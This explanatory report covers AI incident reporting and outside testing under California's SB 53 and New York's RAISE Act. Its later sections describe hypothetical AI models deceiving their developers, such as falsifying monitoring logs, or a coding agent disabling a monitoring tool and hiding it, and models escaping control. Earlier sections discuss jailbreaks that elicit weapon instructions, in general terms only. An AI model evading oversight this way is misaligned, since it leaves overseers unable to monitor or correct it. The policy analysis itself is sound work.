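# Incident reporting and third-party evaluation in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

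## What is AI incident reporting, and why did California and New York legislate on it?

AI incident reporting means collecting information about events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so that a government, a company or the public can respond. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear plants have long had similar reporting rules, but they are new for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counted only four jurisdictions with a reporting mandate specific to such models in November 2025: China, the European Union, South Korea and California. New York's governor signed one into law a month later.

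California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the companies that train the most powerful models to report certain serious events to a state office.

The basic case for such rules is that testing before release misses some failures. Testers look for failures that somebody has thought of, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use brings attacks, purposes and behaviours that nobody anticipated. Automated monitoring after release also misses incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

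### Flaws, near misses, adverse events and evaluation findings

People use "incident" to mean several different things. Suppose a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, makes a chatbot give expert instructions for producing a chemical weapon.

The weakness that lets the jailbreak work is a flaw, even if nobody has noticed it. Wei and Heim call flaws "issues" and distinguish a hazard, which is the weakness alone, from a situation, which is the weakness once the outside world can reach it, as when the model is released. If someone uses the jailbreak to get the instructions and buys some of the ingredients, but the police step in before anyone is harmed, the event is a near miss. If the police arrive too late and the weapon kills people, it is an adverse event, which Wei and Heim call a harm event.

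An evaluation finding is a piece of evidence, not a point on that line. For example, a tester tries many prompts on the model and records that one of them works. The flaw was there before the test. A finding can also be mistaken, for instance if the tester overrates how useful the chemistry is, and it can be good news if no prompt works.

The distinction matters because different people have each kind of information. The developer has its test results, an outside researcher may know about the flaw, the police know about the arrest, and a hospital knows about the victims. A rule that covers only one kind of information reaches only some of these people.

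Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether an event must have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the EU's AI Act limits its "serious incidents" mainly to harm that has happened. The California and New York laws fall somewhere between. Three of the four kinds of event that developers must report involve actual injury or other harm, but the fourth, a model deceiving its own developer, need not. There is also no agreement on how to count incidents, such as whether one jailbreak that works for hundreds of users is one incident or hundreds.

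An AI incident reporting system that collects only deaths and injuries could miss most of the evidence, because it leaves out near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none; another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm events. Whether AI has similar proportions is unknown, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

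### The choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries with established incident reporting, from pesticides to dams, and described the design of any reporting system along seven dimensions. The jailbreak raises a question about each dimension.

| Dimension | Options | What it decides for the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Whether the aim is to fix such weaknesses everywhere or to hold one developer responsible |
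| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Whether the researcher who found it can file a report, and with whom |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whether a bypassed safeguard falls within the system at all |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Whether reporting starts when the prompt works or when somebody is hurt |
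| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Whether the developer may keep quiet |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Whether the developer learns who reported it |
| Follow-up | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether other developers hear of the weakness, and whether anyone checks the repair |

The goal of a reporting system constrains most of the other choices in its design. People are more willing to report their own mistakes when they do not expect a fine, but holding a company accountable requires identifying it and having an authority that can act against it. Wei and Heim found few systems that both encourage this kind of reporting and hold companies accountable, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build two systems.

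Their best example of reporting meant for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator. People trust it because NASA does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details, and because the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. It is much less clear that the model would work in other industries. The federal railroad regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, and only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to participate, because they compete hard and share little technical information.

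There is some evidence that mandatory reporting improves accountability. In research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The same research shows that the wording of these laws matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed that gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. If a reporting threshold is too low, useful reports are hard to find among the useless ones.

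Reporting mandates in other industries mostly cover severe harm, while voluntary channels cover near misses and flaws. Wei and Heim think a mandate alone may produce too little information, because severe events are rare and knowledge of other incidents and flaws is scattered. Legal risk is part of what discourages voluntary reports. In one survey, 72% of physicians were more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

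Following up on a jailbreak report is difficult because a jailbreak is both a safety and a security issue. Other developers need to know about a safety hazard to learn from it, but attackers can also use information about a working attack. Duplicate reporting requirements are another problem. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which makes the data hard to combine. California and New York create a smaller version of this problem by using separate channels for the same AI companies.

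### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's first attempt was stricter than the law it ended up with. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The increase in risk had to come about in one of four ways:

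- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- the theft, escape or misuse of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm.

Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the Attorney General. A jailbreak used to get weapons advice could arguably have qualified as a failure of controls before anyone used the advice to hurt people.

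From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and show the Attorney General the full report on request. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was following the rules, but the developer would still have tested its own models. The bill went well beyond reporting, since it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

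Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on empirical study of what the models can do. The message contains no specific objection to incident reports or audits, so the veto did not rule out either.

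On the same day, Newsom asked three experts to help develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group). In the group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), they promised a draft for public comment, then a final report by summer 2025. According to a summary by the law blog Inside Global Tech, the final report favoured mandatory reporting of adverse events and legal protection for outside testers.

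Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which was still mainly a whistleblower bill when the state Senate passed it in May 2025. By September it had become a transparency law with an incident-reporting duty. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the Working Group's recommendations, and as "much narrower than its predecessor". In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators credit the Working Group. They also argue that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but did not all report consistently enough, and that the government needed prompt notice if a model developed capabilities that threatened the public.

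### New York's parallel bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, on 12 June 2025. This was five days before the Working Group's final report, so only the group's March draft could have influenced that version of the bill. Like SB 1047, the bill covered some events that had not caused harm. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that its "safety incidents" included those giving demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

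Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York makes such changes through a chapter amendment, a follow-up statute that rewrites parts of a bill as agreed with the governor at signing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article that the legislature had passed in 2025. The new article's definitions and findings match California's almost word for word. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes the outcome as close to SB 53 with a few important differences.

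Federal inaction mattered in both states. In his veto message, Newsom had already acknowledged that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the two states as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on a standard.

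### Which companies and risks the laws cover

Both statutes define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework.

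Size thresholds therefore remained despite Newsom's complaint about them. SB 1047 had used the same figure of 10^26, together with a training cost above $100 million. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update these definitions.

The laws chiefly target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Information that is publicly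 accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count, so a jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry would fall outside the definition.

### Timeline

Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the California votes, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) give the course of New York's amendment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and asks Li, Cuéllar and Chayes for advice |
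| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The Working Group releases its draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The California Senate passes SB 53 |
| 12 June 2025 | The New York legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report |
| 12 September 2025 | The California Assembly passes SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
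| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 6 January 2026 | New York lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment |
| 11 March 2026 | The amendment passes its second chamber |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

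## What did the California working group recommend?

The Working Group recommended that government collect reports of harm from AI models already in use, and that outside researchers be able to test those models without fear of bans or lawsuits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written with the group's three co-leads, explains the reasoning. It offers principles for legislators and takes no position on any bill.

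Both recommendations respond to the fact that governments have to make decisions about AI before there is much evidence about its dangers, and by the time better evidence arrives it may be too late to act. The Working Group therefore favoured rules that produce evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their models, outsiders would check what they published, and a reporting system would record what went wrong after release.

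The group used two historical cases to explain why it did not want to rely on companies' own accounts. Oil companies understood the climate effects of their products better than governments did and did not fully share what they knew. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research. Some people who commented on the March 2025 draft found the comparison unfair, since AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The group agreed that the motives may differ. But its argument depends only on the developer knowing more than the public does and profiting from the product, and both are true of AI companies.

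### Why outsiders should test models

Rules that require developers to publish information can only reveal what the developers know, and the Working Group thought developers could not fully understand their own models' risks. At the time, developers or contractors they paid did most of the testing. Bommasani and colleagues argued that third-party evaluation, done by people outside both groups, has three advantages.

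Third-party evaluation offers scale, because thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. It also adds diversity. Developers' staff tend to come from a few places and backgrounds, often not those of the people AI harms most, so they have blind spots. Finally, outsiders are independent, with no commercial reason to play down a bad result.

Outsiders' past findings provide decent support for the first two. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of examples. Outside researchers found weaknesses in models' safeguards in languages with little training data, and removed safeguards altogether by further training a model through the company's own interface.

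In practice, though, Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside testing concentrated on Meta's and OpenAI's models. Testers could download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own machines, so they didn't risk losing an account. Even with thousands of willing testers, some important models may get almost no outside testing. More testers will produce more findings, but the findings won't necessarily be more reliable. People who commented on the draft pointed out that third-party evaluation was an immature field without agreed standards, and the Working Group itself called current methods "nascent and ad hoc".

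The group also expected outside checks to start a "race to the top", in which careful companies gain and careless ones attract scrutiny. It cited no study for this prediction.

### How terms of service deter researchers

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. Companies' usage policies forbid such requests, and their terms of service allow them to close a violator's account or sue. Companies intend these rules to stop criminals, but the rules also apply to honest testers.

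Bommasani and colleagues concluded that these terms suppress safety research. They relied on earlier work rather than a new study, citing Longpre's 2024 paper and quoting a line about companies "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" from *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a 2024 memo to Congress by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both Longpre's paper and the California report, so the report does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

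The original evidence came from account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew about and from informal conversations with their own colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, but the paper withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the one case it described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had found that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". The lost fees came to hundreds of dollars. The paper also noted that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly.

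That shows that suspensions happened, but not how much research the terms prevented. The sample also leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it could understate the problem. Even rare suspensions might deter people, because a researcher who loses an account loses it for all their other work. Some of those who continued reported choosing milder attacks to study, or sharing results only with close contacts.

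### The 2024 open letter and the safe harbor

The Working Group endorsed a researcher safe harbor, a promise or legal rule that good-faith safety testing will not lead to account bans or lawsuits. The proposal comes from an open letter that Longpre and several co-authors released in March 2024. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported over 100 signatories in the first days, and Klyman and colleagues counted over 350 by June. Early signatories included Liang and Deborah Raji, who both later contributed to the California report.

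Software security researchers already had protections of this kind. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post that accompanied the letter, explained why those protections did not help. OpenAI, Google and Meta paid outsiders for reports of security flaws and offered them some legal protection, but mostly for traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, and not for chatbots giving dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later paper from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compared seven leading developers and found that none protected such research comprehensively.

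Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. In particular, it would give up federal claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal and restore any account it had wrongly closed.

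In return, researchers would test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Their conduct would be judged afterwards, so a criminal could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a tester's prompts look the same to a company as an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. They conceded that this would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could examine suspensions afterwards. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution. This matters most for image and video models, because generating some kinds of material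 is a crime whatever the purpose.

The Working Group did not settle who should grant the safe harbor. The open letter's signatories asked companies to grant it voluntarily. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to act, and reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until government compelled them. Bommasani and colleagues supported the idea without choosing between voluntary commitments and legislation. The choice matters for California, which cannot amend the two federal laws. The state could try to restrict what companies put in their contracts, but the Working Group did not discuss how in its report.

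### Getting a flaw report to everyone it affects

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons why telling the developer may not be enough.

One reason is that a model is part of a supply chain. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, for example, its data suppliers should check for real abuse images in the training data, and companies that have built apps on the model should check their apps. The other reason is that different models can share the same flaw. Researchers showed in 2023 that a jailbreak developed on one language model often works on others, including models from different companies.

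The Working Group therefore called for routing mechanisms, shared infrastructure that would pass a finding to every party able to reduce the risk. Those parties would learn of the finding before the public did. The group thought the same infrastructure could probably handle adverse event reports too. The group did not say who should build it or how much notice a developer should get.

In a 2025 paper on the same problem, Longpre and co-authors had described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable. They defined flaws broadly, whether or not they had caused harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed with a survey of 12 reporting systems and a tool of its own. Its co-authors include Bommasani, Liang and Ruth Appel, who also contributed to the California report.

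The survey supports the Working Group's diagnosis. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness, so the person who finds a flaw has to notify each developer that might be affected.

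FLARE-AI is meant to reduce that to one form with six required fields. The form begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool then suggests recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. It sends the report to those the researcher selects and, by default, keeps no copy.

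However, FLARE-AI cannot handle the Working Group's example. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be illegal even as evidence, so the tool stops those reports and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. It also doesn't format reports for regulators. Its authors have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

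### Four choices in an adverse event system

Adverse event reporting is meant to catch problems that testing misses. In Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, three contributors to the California report, used social media as a cautionary example. Nobody required platforms to monitor harm systematically, so policymakers learned about effects on mental health only once there was a crisis.

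The Working Group wanted a government-run system for reports of such harm. Whoever designs one has to make four choices:

- **Events:** which harms, or other unintended and damaging outcomes, people should report.
- **Information:** what a report must contain, and whether the reporter can remain anonymous or have the report kept confidential.
- **Reporters:** who must report and who may.
- **Recipients:** which agencies, companies or members of the public see individual reports or summaries.

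These overlap with the seven dimensions that Wei and Heim later described, but the group's list does not include enforcement. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) later added two more items, a reporting deadline and a set of penalties and protections, both of which a legislature must decide when it writes a mandatory reporting law.

### What the group took from aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity

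The Working Group drew the idea of protecting people who report from American aviation. It cited NASA's confidential system, and the final version of its report added that aviation reporting comes with limited immunity from enforcement. Pilots and airlines also share an interest in avoiding crashes, and Bommasani and colleagues thought reporting works best for such "common interest" risks. AI companies may not be in the same position. Protecting reporters is also not always enough, since participation was low when railroads copied the NASA system.

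Vaccine safety monitoring is the closest model for finding harms that nobody expected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration jointly collect reports of potential side effects after vaccination. A single report proves little about cause, but a pattern across many reports can give officials something to investigate. AI harms may be harder to trace, because someone harmed after months of using an app may not know which model it ran on, or connect the harm with the app at all, whereas a vaccination has a known date and product.

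The Working Group also warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. It gave the reporting of vaccine reactions as an example, although the review it cited covers reporting systems for adverse drug events in general.

The group borrowed its approach to sharing information from cybersecurity. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accepts mandatory and voluntary reports through the same web portal. It shares signs of attack with companies and coordinates disclosure so that those who can fix a vulnerability hear of it before the public does. Coordinated disclosure is the part of this model most like the routing mechanism for AI flaws.

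### The benefits and the difficulties

The case for adverse event reporting built on a recommendation from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body. The archive of NAIAC (2025) dates it to November 2023, and some of the California authors had helped to write it. Bommasani and colleagues described four benefits:

1. Regulators could learn about harms without having to list them in advance.
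2. Companies could fix problems before they led to expensive accidents or recalls.
3. Government and industry would have the same information and could coordinate their response.
4. The system would cost relatively little.

The Working Group cited *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which noted that accident monitoring and investigation had sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Collecting reports probably does little good unless somebody has the means and authority to act on them.

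The Working Group argued that incident reporting is cheap because the agency waits for reports instead of inspecting companies, and because a company pays only when something goes wrong. It also cited an estimate that administering and reviewing CISA's mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. These claims can both be true, because the group was comparing reporting with other ways of regulating AI, and a scheme for a few AI developers would be much smaller than one for the country's critical infrastructure.

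However, someone has to read and understand the reports, which the group identified as one of three challenges. Several people who commented on the draft doubted that California had the technical expertise. Federal capacity also seemed limited. Gailmard and colleagues pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon alone.

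The other two challenges were defining what to report and getting people to report it. A company may fail to report an event because it fears the consequences or because it never noticed the event, and penalties help only with the first problem. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted legal protections or other incentives for reporting, and they stressed that those with a duty to report must be equipped to monitor for the relevant events.

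### The guiding principles

The group offered four principles for California's system. The most contentious, discussed next, is to start with a narrow definition and revise it.

The working group also recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It drew on *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, arguing that this would give a more accurate picture of trends in AI harm. The two kinds of report complement each other because a developer can look at its logs across millions of conversations, but only the user may know what happened after a conversation ended.

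Alongside this principle, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. That would reward testing, but it would also remove the duty on the assumption that testing had found the important problems. Adverse event reporting is needed mainly because testing often misses them. An exemption from some of the paperwork would be easier to defend than one from reporting serious harm.

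The group also wanted the receiving office to share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise. The government could keep the reports confidential to protect companies' secrets, and agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers who might have the same problem.

Finally, the group advised using existing legal powers before creating new ones. As examples, Gailmard and colleagues pointed to the federal regulators of medicines, consumer protection and road safety, which already have powers over unsafe or deceptive products, including those that contain AI. This approach works well if, say, a medical device gives dangerous advice, but it is less clear which existing regulator would deal with a model that deceives its own developer. The Working Group said that reviewing existing powers would also reveal such gaps.

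### Can a narrow definition catch unexpected harms?

The Working Group wanted a reporting system that would find harms nobody had anticipated. But it also wanted the system to begin with "a tightly defined set of harms", which it emphasized more in the final version than in the draft. It worried that many trivial reports would hide the important ones. These aims seem to conflict, because it is hard to tightly define a harm that nobody has anticipated.

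Part of the conflict disappears if the definition is narrow about outcomes but open about causes. A rule that covers any death to which a model contributed is narrow, because there should be few such deaths, but it would still cover a death with a cause nobody had imagined. Bommasani and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they suggested defining incidents by the damage they cause, for example to life, property or financial interests, so that regulators would not need to list every source of risk.

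A definition of this kind still misses new types of harm. If social media companies had been required to report only deaths and property damage, their reports would have shown little about gradual effects on teenagers' mental health. The definition also leaves out near misses. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon, no report would be required until people had died.

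The group recommended revising the definition as evidence came in. Legislators have similarly amended California's data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information. The group also suggested that lawmakers could let agencies widen the criteria, which would be faster.

An agency that reviews the reports it receives will mostly find the kinds of incidents it asked for. If the definition of a reportable incident excludes near misses, ten years of mandatory reports may contain none, and the agency won't be able to tell from them that the definition is too narrow. The working group told agencies to look actively for gaps, but an agency needs another source of information to find them.

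Voluntary reports could be that source if the voluntary channel is much broader than the mandatory one. Gailmard and colleagues recommended this more explicitly than the California report had. They proposed that mandatory reporting at first cover only narrowly defined, severe events, and that voluntary reporting cover less serious harms. The Working Group had mainly divided the system by who reports, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. That leaves a gap, because developers are often the only people who know about a near miss inside the company. They need a way to report events below the mandatory threshold and a reason to do so.

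A reporting system can also control noise without a narrow definition. In FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues accept every kind of flaw and incident and use the opening questions to sort them. They reasoned that a broad intake misses less but requires asking for more structured information. This approach suits a voluntary tool better than a law, because a company that faces a fine for failing to report needs to know in advance what counts.

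So the two aims are compatible if the law requires reports of only a narrow set of incidents and lets developers voluntarily report a wider range. The weakness of this arrangement is that few developers may volunteer reports, as happened with the railroads. The agency would then have only the mandatory reports and little information for revising the requirements.

### What the group left to lawmakers

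The report does not propose the text of a law. Several commenters on the draft report complained that it did not precisely define terms such as "incident" and "harm", and the final version did not resolve this. The group did not set a deadline for incident reports, or a number of deaths or dollar amount of damage at which an event must be reported. It also did not say which office should receive the reports or propose a penalty for companies that fail to file them.

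The group discussed how to decide which companies the rules should cover but proposed no specific thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues compared thresholds based on company size, training cost, the model's performance in tests and its impact in use. They advised against general measures of company size because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They also advised against relying on training compute alone because it is a poor indicator of how widely people use a model or for what, though it could serve as an easy first filter. They considered test results and real-world impact more promising for safety rules, but harder to measure. California and New York nevertheless chose compute and revenue thresholds.

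This left legislators much freedom. A law requiring a report within a day of any serious injury would fit the group's advice, and so would one that allowed a month and covered only mass-casualty events.

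## What must be reported under SB 53, and what happens to a report?

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report four kinds of event, called critical safety incidents, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days of discovering them. Cal OES must review each report but keeps it confidential, and from 2027 it will summarise the reports once a year in anonymous form. These rules, in sections 22757.11 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code, answer most of the questions the Working Group left unresolved.

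The company that trained the model must report an incident. A hospital or app maker that only uses the model has no duty to report, even if its staff notice the problem first. The training company's duty also covers models it hasn't released, so an accident during internal use can count.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition that the California Legislature enacted covers four events, and they differ in how much harm has to happen first.

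| Event | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| **Weight theft or tampering:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them | At least one death or bodily injury as a result |
| **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, probably on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
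| **Loss of control** of a frontier model | At least one death or bodily injury as a result |
| **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None |

A developer must report weight theft or loss of control if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Property damage doesn't count for either. If thieves used stolen weights to take $900 million from banks and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES. If the losses passed $1 billion and the model had carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight, the developer would have to report it as catastrophic harm. Those losses can include damage to intangible property, but not a fall in a company's share price.

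SB 53 is unclear about how much harm from a catastrophic risk must occur before a developer has to report it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of damage above the law's numerical thresholds, but its definition of an incident refers only to "harm" resulting when such a risk materialises. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical attack that could have killed hundreds of people but kills three. If the harm itself must exceed the thresholds, the attack is not reportable, because it did not cause more than 50 casualties. That reading fits the wording better, though a cautious developer would probably report the attack anyway.

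SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The term would clearly cover an AI agent that ignores a command to stop and then shuts off a patient's ventilator. It is much less clear whether it covers a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, because the chatbot may have been working much as usual. If the user dies, the other grounds for reporting may not apply either, since nobody has stolen the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer could therefore know that its model contributed to a death and have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

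SB 53 therefore limits reportable incidents by cause as well as by outcome, whereas the Working Group seemed to favour setting no limit on causes.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that the catastrophic thresholds apply to a single incident, and SB 53 has no rule for adding up smaller harms with a common cause. Their example is a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but stays below both thresholds. European financial firms, by contrast, must combine related computer failures when they decide whether to notify regulators. The objection is strongest for catastrophic harm, because a single injury is already enough for weight theft and loss of control.

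The act's whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code, contain a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the act, reproduces these rules in full. Under the wider definition, theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. But this definition only helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect. Gomez and colleagues quote it when they discuss reporting by developers, which makes the developers' duty look slightly broader than it is.

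### When a model deceives its developer

Deception can be reportable without any harm, but only if five conditions all hold:

1. **The model uses deceptive techniques.** A model that openly ignores an instruction, or breaks through a barrier without hiding it, does not meet this condition.
2. **It deceives its own developer.** Lying to a user or tricking another company's security system is not enough.
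3. **It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** Falsifying the logs that staff use to check on the model would qualify. Inventing a source in an answer to an engineer probably would not.
4. **It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.**
5. **The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.**

The fourth condition exempts deception only during a test designed to elicit it. If engineers build a scenario to find out whether a model will secretly disable its monitoring, and it does, they have nothing to report. But the exemption doesn't apply if the same model falsifies its logs during an ordinary test of its coding ability.

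Exempting deliberate tests makes sense because developers would be less eager to look for deception if they were legally required to report every case they elicited. Cal OES would also receive many reports of behaviour that happened only because someone provoked it. But such a test may provide the earliest evidence that a model can deceive its developer, and the exemption keeps that evidence out of incident reports.

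The fifth condition is the hardest to apply. Evading the developer's control is one of the three routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53, so such deception is often a sign of catastrophic risk. But someone still has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute doesn't define "materially" or set a baseline for the comparison.

A coding agent might switch off a monitoring tool to finish a task faster, then hide that it did so. Engineers could disagree about whether this is a harmless shortcut or evidence that the model would also hide something much worse. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has a commercial reason to choose the milder interpretation. If it does, Cal OES may never learn of the incident.

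### What a report contains and when it is due

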